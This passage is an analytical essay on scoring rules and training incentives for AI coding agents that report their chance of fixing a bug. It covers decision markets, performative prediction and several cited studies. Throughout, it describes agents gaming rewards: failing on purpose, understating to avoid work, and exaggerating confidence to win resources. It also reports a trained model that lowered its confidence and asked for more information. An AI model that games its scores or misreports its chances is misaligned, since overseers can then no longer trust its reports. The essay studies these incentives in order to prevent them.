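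Under the Brier score alone, the agent has the opposite incentive. With p = 0.9, it expects −0.09 if it reports honestly and gets the bug. If it reports 0.49, the engineer gets the bug and the agent receives 0. Any agent that is less than certain of success gains by doing this, so the engineers end up with nearly all the work. The agent no longer has to fail on purpose to escape the Brier penalty, as it did when the company scored every attempt. It only has to report a low probability, and because it then never attempts the bug, the company has no failed forecast that would reveal the problem.

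In both cases the agent compares V(p), the value of reporting truthfully, with what it receives when it doesn't get the bug. V(p) is above 0 under success plus Brier, so the agent tries to get the bug, but it is below 0 under Brier alone, so the agent tries to avoid it.

These incentives affect training only if the bar affects which reports the program scores. A company doesn't create them if it has its agent attempt every training task and applies the bar only after training ends. They appear when the company keeps training the agent on results from its real work, because it then has outcomes only for the bugs it assigned to the agent.

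### Two options and one result

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which forecasts are used to choose between actions. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets" in 1999. In these markets, traders forecast the outcome of each possible action, the principal takes the action with the best forecast, and the forecasts for the other actions are void. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) showed that this gives forecasters a reason to lie, even when there is only one.

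Boeken and colleagues rework their example with the Brier score. One option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the principal picks the first option and the forecaster expects a score of −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the principal picks the second and the forecaster expects about −0.19. The forecaster expects a better score from the second option because its result is easier to predict, so misreporting leaves the principal with the worse option.

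The lie would be very hard to catch because it concerned an option that nobody tried. The forecast for the option the principal chose was exactly right, so a principal who checked the forecaster's record would find perfect calibration.

Othman and Sandholm also proved that no scoring rule can fully solve the problem for a principal who chooses by a fixed rule with no element of chance. Two forecasters may agree about the option the principal will choose but disagree about the other. Both expect the same reward from any given report, because nobody will see how the other option would have turned out. No reward can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief.

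A weaker guarantee is possible. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule "quasi-strictly proper" if the forecaster loses by misreporting any option that the principal might take, and gains nothing by misreporting the others. Othman and Sandholm had found such a rule for a principal who picks the option most likely to succeed. It pays 2c − c² after a success and −c² after a failure, which equals success plus Brier. In the example, an honest forecaster expects 0.25 if the principal takes the 50% option and 0.0625 if it takes the 25% option, so the forecaster benefits when the principal takes the better one.

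Yet success plus Brier made the coding agent exaggerate, because the agent receives a score only for its own work, whereas Othman and Sandholm's forecaster receives one whichever option the principal takes. Suppose the engineers fix half of these bugs, which would be a good reason to set the bar at 0.5. If the agent also forecast the engineer's result, and the program scored that forecast by the same rule, the agent would expect 0.5² = 0.25 from leaving the bug to the engineer. An agent with a 0.4 chance of success expects only 0.16 from attempting the bug and reporting honestly, so it would do better to let the engineer have it.

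The temptation to misreport returns when there are several forecasters. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns 0 because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 1/9 on average under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast. The company then invests in the option the expert believes is worse. Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm showed that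 every scoring rule has a similar flaw in a market where the principal always takes the option with the highest forecast.

### Selling the forecaster a share

A principal may not need a forecast for every option and could ask only which one is best and how well it is likely to turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make an expert answer both questions honestly when the principal always follows the recommendation.

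They find that all such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of value the principal obtains, so an expert who owns shares wants the project to go as well as possible. To learn how well the expert expects it to go, the principal can sell the shares at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, and the number of shares bought reveals the project's expected value.

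Success plus Brier works this way. An agent that reports c in effect buys 2c shares, each worth 1 if the fix works, for a total price of c². The price of the next share rises steadily from 0 to 1, reaching c when the agent has bought 2c shares. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success buys 1.4 shares for 0.49 and expects them to pay 0.98, so its expected profit is 0.49, as before.

The number of shares can't be negative, because an expert who had bet against the project would recommend a bad option. This is the same as the earlier condition that the reward for success must be at least as large as the reward for failure.

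Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a principal who wants the expert to recommend the best option can give it a strict reason to report that option's expected value honestly, but nothing else about its results. When a fix either works or fails, the expected value is enough to work out the probability of success. With more than two outcomes, fixes with very different risks can have the same expected value. Suppose one fix is certain to solve most of a problem, which is worth 6 to the company. Another has an 80% chance of solving all of it, worth 10, and a 20% chance of corrupting customer data, a loss of 10. Both have an expected value of 6. The company can get the agent to reveal the 6, but it can't also give the agent a strict reason to reveal the 20% chance of corruption without giving it a reason to recommend the wrong fix in some cases.

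An extra reward for forecasting corruption accurately would create the same problem as in Othman and Sandholm's example. The reward would be highest for fixes whose effects are easy to forecast, so the agent would start recommending those.

Boeken and colleagues show how to avoid this problem when the options differ enough in value. Suppose all values lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than 0.05. It can then set the agent's total reward to the value obtained plus a forecasting reward that varies between 0 and 0.05. The forecasting reward is too small to change which option the agent recommends, but it still makes an honest forecast the best one. If the company doesn't know how far apart its options are, the agent might recommend a worse option that is easier to forecast, but it would never give up more than 0.05 of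 expected value to do so.

### Paying the agent to decline

For the coding agent, the simplest fix is a constant reward of 0.25 whenever the engineer gets the bug. An agent exactly at the bar expects the same reward from an honest attempt, since 0.5² = 0.25. An agent above the bar expects p², which is more than 0.25, so it does better by taking the bug. An agent below the bar could exaggerate and report 0.5, but it would then expect only p − 0.25, less than the 0.25 it gets for declining. The agent therefore does best by being honest about which side of the bar it is on.

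If the bar is t, the payment should be t². If the company raised the bar to 0.8 but left the payment at 0.25, every agent with a chance of success between about 0.56 and 0.8 would exaggerate it to get the work.

Below the bar, the company still learns nothing from the exact number the agent reports. An agent with a 0.2 chance of success receives 0.25 whether it reports 0.2, 0.01 or 0.49. That hardly matters if the company only wants to know when to call an engineer.

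A more serious drawback is that the agent gains less, and sometimes nothing, from getting better at hard bugs. Suppose it could raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.45 by reading more of the code before it reports. If it attempted every bug, its expected reward would rise from 0.09 to about 0.20. With the fixed reward for declining, it receives 0.25 either way. Raising its chance from 0.4 to 0.6 increases its expected reward by only 0.11, compared with 0.20 if it attempted every bug. A weak agent at the start of training might learn to decline almost everything, and would then get no practice at the bugs it declined.

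### Early warning and effort

Companies have the same difficulty with human employees. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) studied why bad news is slow to reach the top of an organisation, even though early warning is most useful when the news is bad. In their model, an agent starts a project and chooses how hard to work, which the company can't observe. The agent then privately learns the project's chance of success, which tends to be higher if the agent has worked hard. The agent reports this chance, and the company then decides whether to cancel the project. The company can set different wages for success, failure and cancellation, but none below some minimum.

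If the company never cancels the project, it can get honest early warnings at no extra cost. The cheapest contract that makes the agent work hard pays more for success than for failure, whatever the agent reports, so the agent loses nothing by telling the truth. The company can still act on a warning, for example by licensing another firm's technology in case its own fails. As long as the project runs to its end, the outcome still reflects, on average, how hard the agent worked.

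Cancelling a project removes that evidence, because nobody finds out how it would have ended. It also gives the agent a reason to hide bad news, unless cancellation pays more than failure. The company therefore has to pay a wage for cancellation that falls between the wages for failure and success. If it wants to cancel projects whose chance of success is below z, that wage must equal what an agent with a chance of exactly z would expect to earn by continuing. The 0.25 for declined bugs follows the same principle.

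The intermediate wage makes the agent honest, but it also goes to agents whose projects are in trouble because they didn't work hard. To see how much this can cost the company, suppose success is worth 60 to it, failure costs it 60, and the minimum wage is 0. An agent that doesn't work hard draws up one plan, whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that works hard draws up two such plans and keeps the better one, at a personal cost equal to 1 in wages. The table gives the lowest wages that make drawing up the second plan worthwhile for the agent.

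| The company cancels if the chance is below | Wage for success | Wage if cancelled | Average wage | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never cancels) | 6.0 | – | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.36 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

Drawing up a second plan raises the average chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. If the company never cancels, a wage of 6 for success is enough, because it raises the agent's expected pay by 1, which is exactly what the extra work costs. If the company cancels every project below 0.5, the agent gets the same wage for a project with a 0.4 chance as for one with a 0.1 chance. The agent then gains less from a second plan, and the wage for success has to double to 12. The company could also stop paying for the extra work and offer only the minimum wage, which would give it an average profit of 15.

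Any project with a chance of success below 0.5 loses money on average, but the company does better if it promises to cancel only those below about 0.36. Projects just under 0.5 lose little on average, and letting them run ties the agent's pay more closely to its work. Levitt and Snyder prove that a company that wants hard work always does better to let some losing projects continue than to cancel them all.

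This promise is hard to keep because once the agent has reported a 0.4 chance of success, the company would rather cancel the project, just as Soviet planners were tempted to raise a target after a good year. If the agent expects this, the company has to pay the wages in the last row, and its profit falls to 16.5. If the stakes were 50 instead of 60, the profit would be 12.3, and the company would earn more, 12.7, by ignoring early warnings and letting every project run.

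Levitt and Snyder suggest that managers can make such a promise believable by being too busy to interfere, or by moving a team off site and giving it more control over its budget. A company can also ask someone who had no part in the work, such as an outside auditor, who has little reason to hide bad news because it doesn't reflect on them. It could similarly ask a second AI system to assess the agent's chances, and rewarding that system for a warning wouldn't weaken the agent's incentive to work. The second system would have to be a good judge, though, and the second copies that Kaddour and colleagues used for this weren't good judges.

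Less of this applies to an AI system in training. It has a reason to save effort only if its training penalizes effort. Levitt and Snyder's result arises because the company has to pay wages, which hardly matters here because larger rewards cost the company nothing.

But larger rewards don't help with every bug. The agent in the model chooses how hard to work before it learns its chance of success, so it can hope to end up above the 0.5 bar. A coding agent, however, may see at once that a bug is very hard. If no realistic amount of work would raise its chance of success to 0.5, it gains nothing by trying, no matter how large the reward for success is.

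### Testing some of the declined bugs

The other fix is to test some of the low reports. Chen and Kash showed that a principal can make honesty strictly best for every option by giving each one some chance of being chosen, even if its forecast is poor, and dividing each score by the chance that option had of being chosen. Chen and colleagues proved that when several experts revise a shared forecast, honesty cannot be strictly best without this randomness. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they think these are unlikely to be useful in practice.

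Suppose the company gives the agent a random 10% of the bugs it rates below 0.5, and multiplies the reward by ten in those cases. An agent with p = 0.4 that honestly reports 0.4 receives nothing nine times in ten. The tenth time, it gets 6.4 if its fix works and −1.6 if it fails. On average this comes to

0.1 × (0.4 × 6.4 − 0.6 × 1.6) = 0.16,

which is slightly more than the 0.15 it could expect by claiming 0.5. The 10% and the factor of ten cancel, so for every possible report the agent expects the same reward as if it attempted every bug.

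Without the multiplication, the agent would earn only 0.016 for the honest report and would still exaggerate. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know is less likely to be marked, unless the assistant gives it correspondingly more weight when it is marked.

The company doesn't have to send a random share of the highly rated bugs to the engineer, because it isn't asking the agent to forecast the engineer's work. The table shows the agent's best report under each scheme, with its expected reward in brackets.

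| Success probability p | Scored only if assigned | 0.25 for declining | 10% of declined bugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | anything below 0.5 (0) | anything below 0.5 (0.25) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| 0.3 | 0.5 (0.05) | anything below 0.5 (0.25) | 0.3 (0.09) |
| 0.4 | 0.5 (0.15) | anything below 0.5 (0.25) | 0.4 (0.16) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.6 (0.36) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (0.81) | 0.9 (0.81) | 0.9 (0.81) |

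In the last column, the reward increases over the whole range of p, so the agent also has a reason to get better at hard bugs.

This causes some failed fixes. If the agent declines 1,000 bugs that it has a 25% chance of fixing, and the company gives it 100 of them anyway, about 75 of those attempts fail. Chen and colleagues point out that experts may not believe a principal who says it might take an option it has just learned is bad. The chance of taking such an option can be as small as the principal likes, and the experts don't need to know it in advance, as long as they are sure it isn't zero.

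But testing fewer bugs makes the rewards noisier. If the agent attempted every bug, you would need about 16,000 bugs for each of the two reports to show, by a margin of two standard errors, that an honest 0.4 earns more on average than a claim of 0.5. If the company tested 10% of the declined bugs, you would need about 80,000, and at 1%, where the program multiplies rewards by a hundred, over 700,000. A training program that caps large rewards would undo the repair. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the honest report of 0.4 would earn −0.02 on average, and the agent would go back to claiming 0.5.

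The company must also know how likely each bug was to be assigned to the agent. If a manager hands back whichever declined bugs look interesting, nobody knows what factor to multiply by. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the factor would be enough, but that it is unclear whether one exists.

Levitt and Snyder mention the same repair in a footnote. A company can continue a small random share of the projects it would otherwise cancel and pay a very large wage if one of them succeeds. In the example with stakes of 60, it could cancel nine in ten of the projects below 0.5, pay nothing for a cancelled one, and pay 60 instead of 6 for a success among the rest. The agent then has the same reason to work hard as if the company never cancelled anything. The average wage falls back to 4 and the profit rises to 20.5, more than under any contract in the table of wages. This assumes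 the agent doesn't mind risk.

There is some evidence that learning systems can use scores of this kind. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a group of learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner chooses among several actions using what it knows about the situation, and sees only the result of the action it takes. Strictly proper decision scoring rules allowed the agents to learn such a problem together, though these agents were not language models reporting on their own work.

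A software company may be able to avoid most of the losses from failed fixes by sending each declined bug to the engineer while still having the agent attempt it, testing the agent's fix, and then discarding that fix. The company can then score every report without multiplying anything, and the only added expense is computing time. It acts on the agent's warning but still sees how the agent's attempt would have ended, which is the case where Levitt and Snyder found early warning to be free. This works only when a failed attempt does no harm. An agent that negotiates with a customer or repairs a live database can't make a practice attempt while somebody else does the real work.

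## When the prediction changes the outcome

Suppose the company now has its agent attempt every bug, whatever the agent reports. The report can still affect the result, because the company uses it to decide how much support to give. It might send an engineer to help after a low report, or allow more computing time after a high one. Let p(c) be the agent's chance of success after it reports c and the company responds.

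An accurate report has to account for its own effect on the outcome. If the agent reports 0.7 and the company's response leaves it with a 70% chance of success, the report is a fixed point, meaning that the reported probability c equals the resulting probability p(c). Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for such forecasts. If c and p(c) can be far apart, the principal can't conclude anything useful from c.

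### When every report is wrong

Suppose the company sends an engineer whenever the agent reports less than a 0.5 chance of fixing a bug. The agent fixes 80% of these bugs with help and 40% without. If it reports 0.4, the engineer comes and its chance rises to 0.8, but if it then reports 0.8, nobody comes and its chance is 0.4. Every report below 0.5 is too low and every other report is too high, so the agent can't report accurately even if it knows exactly how the company will respond.

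Under success plus Brier, the agent does best by reporting just under 0.5. A report of 0.49 brings in the engineer and earns about 0.54 on average, while a report of 0.5 earns 0.15. The company will find that 80% of the fixes rated at 0.49 work.

No report is accurate here because the agent's chance of success jumps at c = 0.5. If p(c) is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point, where the report equals the chance of success. The company could remove the jump by sending the engineer with probability 1 − c. The agent's chance of success would then be 0.8 − 0.4c, and a report of about 0.57 would be accurate. But the agent would still do best by understating its chance. Reporting about 0.44 would bring the engineer more often and give the agent a 62% chance of success.

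There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the chance of a run once they are published. Their expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. But the AI gets the best expected score, −0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which leads readers to withdraw enough money to make the chance of a run about 95%.

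### Why 0.85 beats an honest 0.70

Now suppose the company allows more computing time when the agent is more confident, so as not to waste it on hopeless bugs. Let

p(c) = 0.49 + 0.3c,

so that the agent's chance rises from 49% if it reports 0 to 79% if it reports 1. These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem, and the results below follow from them by arithmetic, not from an experiment. The only accurate report is 0.70, because 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.70.

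Under the Brier score alone, the agent's expected reward is

−p(c) + 2cp(c) − c² = −0.49 + 0.68c − 0.4c².

The expected score is highest when the agent reports c = 0.68/0.8 = 0.85, although its true chance of success is then only 0.745. The penalty for misreporting is 0.105², or about 0.011. But the extra computing time makes success more predictable, which lowers the other part of the Brier penalty, p(1 − p), from 0.21 to 0.19. Exaggerating therefore gives an expected score of −0.201, which is better than the −0.21 from honest reporting.

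Adding a reward of 1 for success, which stopped the agent from failing on purpose, doubles its exaggeration from 10.5 percentage points to 21. The expected reward becomes 0.98c − 0.4c², which is still rising at c = 1, so the agent reports that it is certain to succeed although its true chance is 0.79. That report has an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for an honest one.

The table shows how the distortion grows with the report's influence. In each row the accurate report is 0.70, and the true chance of success after the agent's best report is in brackets.

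| Rise in p(c) as c goes from 0 to 1 | Best report, Brier alone | Best report, success + Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.725 (0.703) | 0.788 (0.709) |
| 0.2 | 0.767 (0.713) | 0.933 (0.747) |
| 0.3 | 0.850 (0.745) | 1.000 (0.790) |

The exaggeration has some benefit for the company, because more bugs get fixed. But the company is handing out computing time based on false numbers, and might have used that time better elsewhere.

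### What determines the error

An agent that reports c earns, on average, the height of the tangent to V at c, measured at its true chance p(c). This is V(c) + V′(c)(p(c) − c). Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the error in the best report, as long as that report lies strictly between 0 and 1:

c − p(c) = p′(c) × V′(c)/V″(c).

Here p′(c) is how strongly the report affects the chance of success. As before, V′(c) is the extra reward for succeeding rather than failing, and the curvature V″(c) sets the penalty for misreporting.

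The error is zero only if a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome, or if success and failure earn the same reward at that report. Under the Brier score alone, they earn the same reward only at 0.5. An accurate report is therefore the best one only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the response p(c) is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then for any smooth strictly proper rule, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Some other report can score higher even when a unique fixed point exists and the world dampens the effect of every forecast.

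The formula also shows why solving this problem conflicts with preventing deliberate failure. To keep the agent from failing on purpose, success must earn at least as much as failure. But whenever success earns strictly more, the agent has a reason to make any report that improves its chances. With the Brier score alone, V′(c)/V″(c) is c − 1/2, and adding a reward of 1 for success raises it to c. Compared with the Brier score alone, this makes the distortion larger for reports above 0.25 and smaller for reports below it. Doubling the weight on the Brier score would lower the ratio to c − 1/4, but it would also give the agent a reason to abandon difficult bugs.

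Oesterheld and colleagues use the same relationship to bound the error of the best report. Suppose a change in the report changes the chance of success by at most L times as much. Under the Brier score, the error is then at most L times the distance between the report and one half. The coding agent's error is exactly this large, at 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The distance is never more than one half, so the error can't exceed L/2. Under the logarithmic rule, the largest possible error is about 0.22L, less than half as large. If that rule were its only reward, the agent would report just under 0.80, and its true chance of success would be 0.73.

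### Rules that shrink the error

When there are only two outcomes, a principal who knows L can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues use a curve with slope V′(c) = e^(Kc), so V′(c)/V″(c) equals 1/K at every report. In the example, K = 6 limits the error to 5 percentage points and K = 30 limits it to 1. The slope is always positive, so this curve also never rewards deliberate failure.

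The drawback is that some reports matter far more than others. With K = 6, an agent that overstates a true chance of 0.8 loses 37 times as much as one that overstates a chance of 0.2 by the same amount. With K = 30, it loses 66 million times as much. An agent trained this way might learn to be accurate about high probabilities and learn little about the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They also prove that under any rule that guarantees a small error, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks, even among moderate probabilities.

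With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the company records each fix as complete, partial or failed, and the agent states a probability for each. V is then a curved surface above a triangle of possible forecasts. With two outcomes, the agent can only move its report up or down, and a steep enough curve keeps it close to the truth. On a surface, it can also move sideways to another forecast at the same height. For any proper rule, the company could respond to forecasts in a way that makes this sideways move shift the actual probabilities toward a higher reward. The unavoidable error is at least proportional to the report's influence, though the constant in the proof is small, about 0.013 when the influence is weak. The result therefore rules out near-perfect accuracy, but the forecasts may still be accurate enough to be useful.

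Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the errors under the Brier score. With two outcomes and a p(c) that rises in a straight line, the largest error matched their limit for slopes up to 0.5, where it reached 25 percentage points. It fell for steeper slopes, because a report can't exceed 1 and because almost any report nearly comes true if p(c) rises almost as fast as c. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and solved 948 within the time limit. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.10, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. Errors were larger when the accurate forecast was far from giving every outcome the same probability, and this distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the prediction's influence on the outcome. These are toy cases, and nobody knows how closely their responses resemble those of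 real organisations.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Whether a trained system ends up at 0.70 or 0.85 depends on how training adjusts the report. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual terms. It calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performatively optimal prediction has the best expected score after counting its own influence. A performatively stable prediction has the best expected score when the outcomes it causes are held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

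Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With suitable parameters, the coin behaves like the coding agent, so its stable forecast is 0.70 and its optimal forecast is 0.85. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

Whether the optimum or the fixed point is preferable depends on what the principal wants. Much of this literature starts from a decision-maker, such as a bank, that wants to minimise its own losses. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) seek the optimum in *Outside the Echo Chamber* because stable predictions can lead to much larger losses for such a decision-maker. But a company that asks its agent for a probability wants a number it can believe, so it needs the fixed point.

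The simplest way to reach a fixed point is to retrain repeatedly. If the agent starts by reporting 0.90, the company finds that 76% of its fixes work and trains it to report 0.76. With that report, 71.8% work, and the next two rounds give 70.5% and 70.2%. Each round shrinks the error to 30% of its previous size. Retraining succeeds whenever p(c) changes by less than c does. It fails for the company that sends an engineer for every report below 0.5, because the agent would alternate between 0.8 and 0.4 forever.

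Gradient training on observed outcomes reaches the same report in smaller steps. After each attempt, the program treats the outcome as fixed and moves the report in the direction that would have improved its score. Under the Brier score, the average step is proportional to p(c) − c. An agent that reports 0.85 succeeds 74.5% of the time, so on average its report moves down until it reaches 0.70. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this a stop-gradient because the calculation ignores how the report affected the outcome.

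Reinforcement learning on real outcomes accounts for that effect. In a method such as GRPO, each attempt gets the company support that its own report prompts and is scored on its own result. Attempts that report 0.85 earn an average reward of −0.201 and those that report 0.70 earn −0.21, so training makes reports of 0.85 more common. Oesterheld and colleagues accordingly say that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, search for the performative optimum. So does Q-learning, another common method, which estimates the reward for each option and picks the highest.

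The reward for success also makes the distortion easier to find in training. Under the Brier score alone, you would need about 6,300 attempts with each report to show, by two standard errors, that reporting 0.85 earns more than reporting 0.70. Under success plus Brier, you would need only about 530 attempts with each to show that reporting 1 earns more than reporting 0.70.

None of this happens if every attempt in training gets the same support, whatever the agent reports. The agent then learns its true chance of success under those conditions. Its reports will become inaccurate when the company starts responding to them, but the agent will have had no incentive to exaggerate, and the company can correct the error by retraining on the new results.

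Reinforcement learning can also be adapted to seek fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues point to one technique, decoupled approval. With it, the coding agent would produce two reports independently. The company would act on one, and the program would score the other against the result. The scored report can't affect the outcome, so a reward for success adds the same amount on average whatever that report is. If the agent usually reports 0.85, its fixes work 74.5% of the time, and scored reports near 0.745 do best. Training therefore lowers the agent's reports until they reach the fixed point, 0.70.

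Spreading the influence over many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market gets close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence. Suppose the company has ten separate systems assess each bug, scores each system by the Brier rule, and sets the computing time by their average report. Each system then has a tenth of the influence, and the best report for each is about 0.71, while the true chance is just over 0.70.

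A method that finds fixed points doesn't necessarily find good ones. In the bank example, repeated retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from any forecast above 0.6 it leads to 0.9. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this method safer than an AI that chooses the outcome with the best score, but they think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence. An AI that predicts its own work can't meet that condition.

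### Experiments on trained systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether simple learning systems exploit their influence on what they predict. In one test, a system predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Systems trained with ordinary gradient training did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst with altered versions of the best. With this addition, systems often learned to make the bad prediction to get an easier task later.

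The result matters for any developer that trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score. Even if each version was trained by a method that doesn't reward it for influencing the outcome, choosing by score favours versions whose influence raises their score. In the coding example, a version that happened to report 0.85 would beat an honest one. Krueger and colleagues prevented the behaviour in their simple tests by moving the systems between copies of the environment, so that none benefited later from its own influence, but this did not work well in a simulation of content recommendation.

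*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes another toy experiment, in which the environment rewarded predictors for influencing outcomes. Predictors trained to compete for accuracy, so that one's gain was another's loss, did not learn to influence outcomes. In predictors that had already learned to do so, the same competition eliminated the behavior faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did.

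None of these systems forecast its own success. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an AI system on self-assessments that change its chance of success and then checked whether its reports settle at a fixed point or at the distorted optimum.

The closest work is *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), in which Li, Wu and colleagues trained language models to state their confidence before answering a question. The number was already in the text when the model worked out its answer, so in principle writing "0.9" instead of "0.2" could change that answer, even if nobody else responded to the number. Training greatly improved calibration. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the expected calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.52 to 0.10.

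Like Ma and colleagues, Li and colleagues compared separate rewards for the confidence and the answer with shared rewards for the whole response. Shared rewards should encourage a model to overstate its confidence if that improved its answers. On programming questions, the calibration error was 0.15 with separate rewards and 0.23 with shared ones, but on mathematics it was slightly lower with shared rewards, at 0.09 against 0.12. This error measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether models inflated their reports to improve their results.

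The way they scored confidence would have weakened any such effect, because they compared each report with the success rate of the whole group of attempts at the same question, and one report could change only one result in that average. When they later trained a model for calibration alone, it did learn to change the outcome, but by failing, as Tan and colleagues' models had. Given a simple vector problem, it reported a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more information.

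Two other studies from 2026 show that a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour can affect each other through training, even when the model never sees its own description as it acts. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) rewarded a model when its account of how it handles certain requests matched what it did. Training could produce a match by changing either the account or the behaviour, so a reward for agreement doesn't determine which will change. When training changed the account, another model that used it to predict refusals improved from 36% to 92%. When training changed the behaviour, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%.

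In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. This can happen even when researchers only want to improve the predictions. For a coding agent, training its reports could therefore change its success rate, p, and the company would have to measure p again after training.

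The theory would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could train two copies of a coding agent, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with decoupled reports, and give each copy more computing time when it states higher confidence. They could then compare each copy's reports with its success rate over repeated attempts. If the theory is right, the first copy should overstate its chances by more than the second, and the gap should widen as the reward for success increases.

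## Scoring methods that do not pay for predictable outcomes

The expected Brier penalty is the sum of (c − p)², the penalty for misreporting, and p(1 − p), which shrinks as the outcome becomes easier to predict. An agent that fails on purpose, or steers the company toward a task with a predictable result, does so to reduce p(1 − p). Neither trick would help if the company could penalize it only by (c − p)². But the company doesn't know p, and a single attempt reveals only whether the agent succeeded.

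### Why an ordinary score isn't enough

The company can solve part of the problem by asking for a separate forecast for each way it might respond. When it sent an engineer for every report below 0.5, no single report could be accurate, because the engineer raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. A pair of forecasts, 0.8 with the engineer and 0.4 without, is accurate whatever the company does. This works only if the report affects the outcome through the company's response and in no other way. That may not be true of a model that reads its own stated confidence while it works.

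Even when an accurate forecast exists, an ordinary score may reward a false one more. Boeken and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score under which a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable outcome can score higher than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and success plus Brier are all such scores. With each, the principal could respond to forecasts in a way that makes the highest-scoring forecast false, even about the option the principal then takes.

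Their example changes the principal's rule in the earlier choice between a 50% option and a 25% option. The principal now takes the 25% option only if the forecaster rates it at 0.4 or more and the 50% option at 0.4 or less. An honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of −0.25, because the principal takes the 50% option. A forecaster that reports 0.4 for both has a higher expected score, −0.21, although it overstates the chance of the option taken by 15 percentage points. If the principal chooses at random a third of the time, lying still has a higher expected score than honesty, about −0.22 compared with −0.24.

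Few principals would follow such an odd rule. The theorem shows only that no ordinary score works for every possible response, so a score may still work for a principal whose response is known.

### Estimating the gap from several attempts

The remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose is to observe several attempts after the same report and estimate how far the report is from the success rate. If a share r of n attempts succeeds, the penalty under their formula is

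(c − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Suppose the agent reports 0.9 and three of its four attempts succeed. Then r is 0.75, and the penalty is

0.15² − (0.75 × 0.25)/3 = 0.0225 − 0.0625 = −0.04.

The subtraction corrects for luck. In four attempts, even an honest agent's success rate will often differ from its report, so (c − r)² alone overstates the true squared gap, (c − p)², by p(1 − p)/n on average. With the correction, the average penalty is exactly (c − p)². When the true gap is near zero, an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero, so a report that seems too high can receive a negative penalty, which is a small bonus.

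The table shows the penalties for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time.

| Successes in four attempts | Chance | Penalty for reporting 0.9 | Penalty for reporting 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 42.2% | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average | | 0.0225 | 0 |

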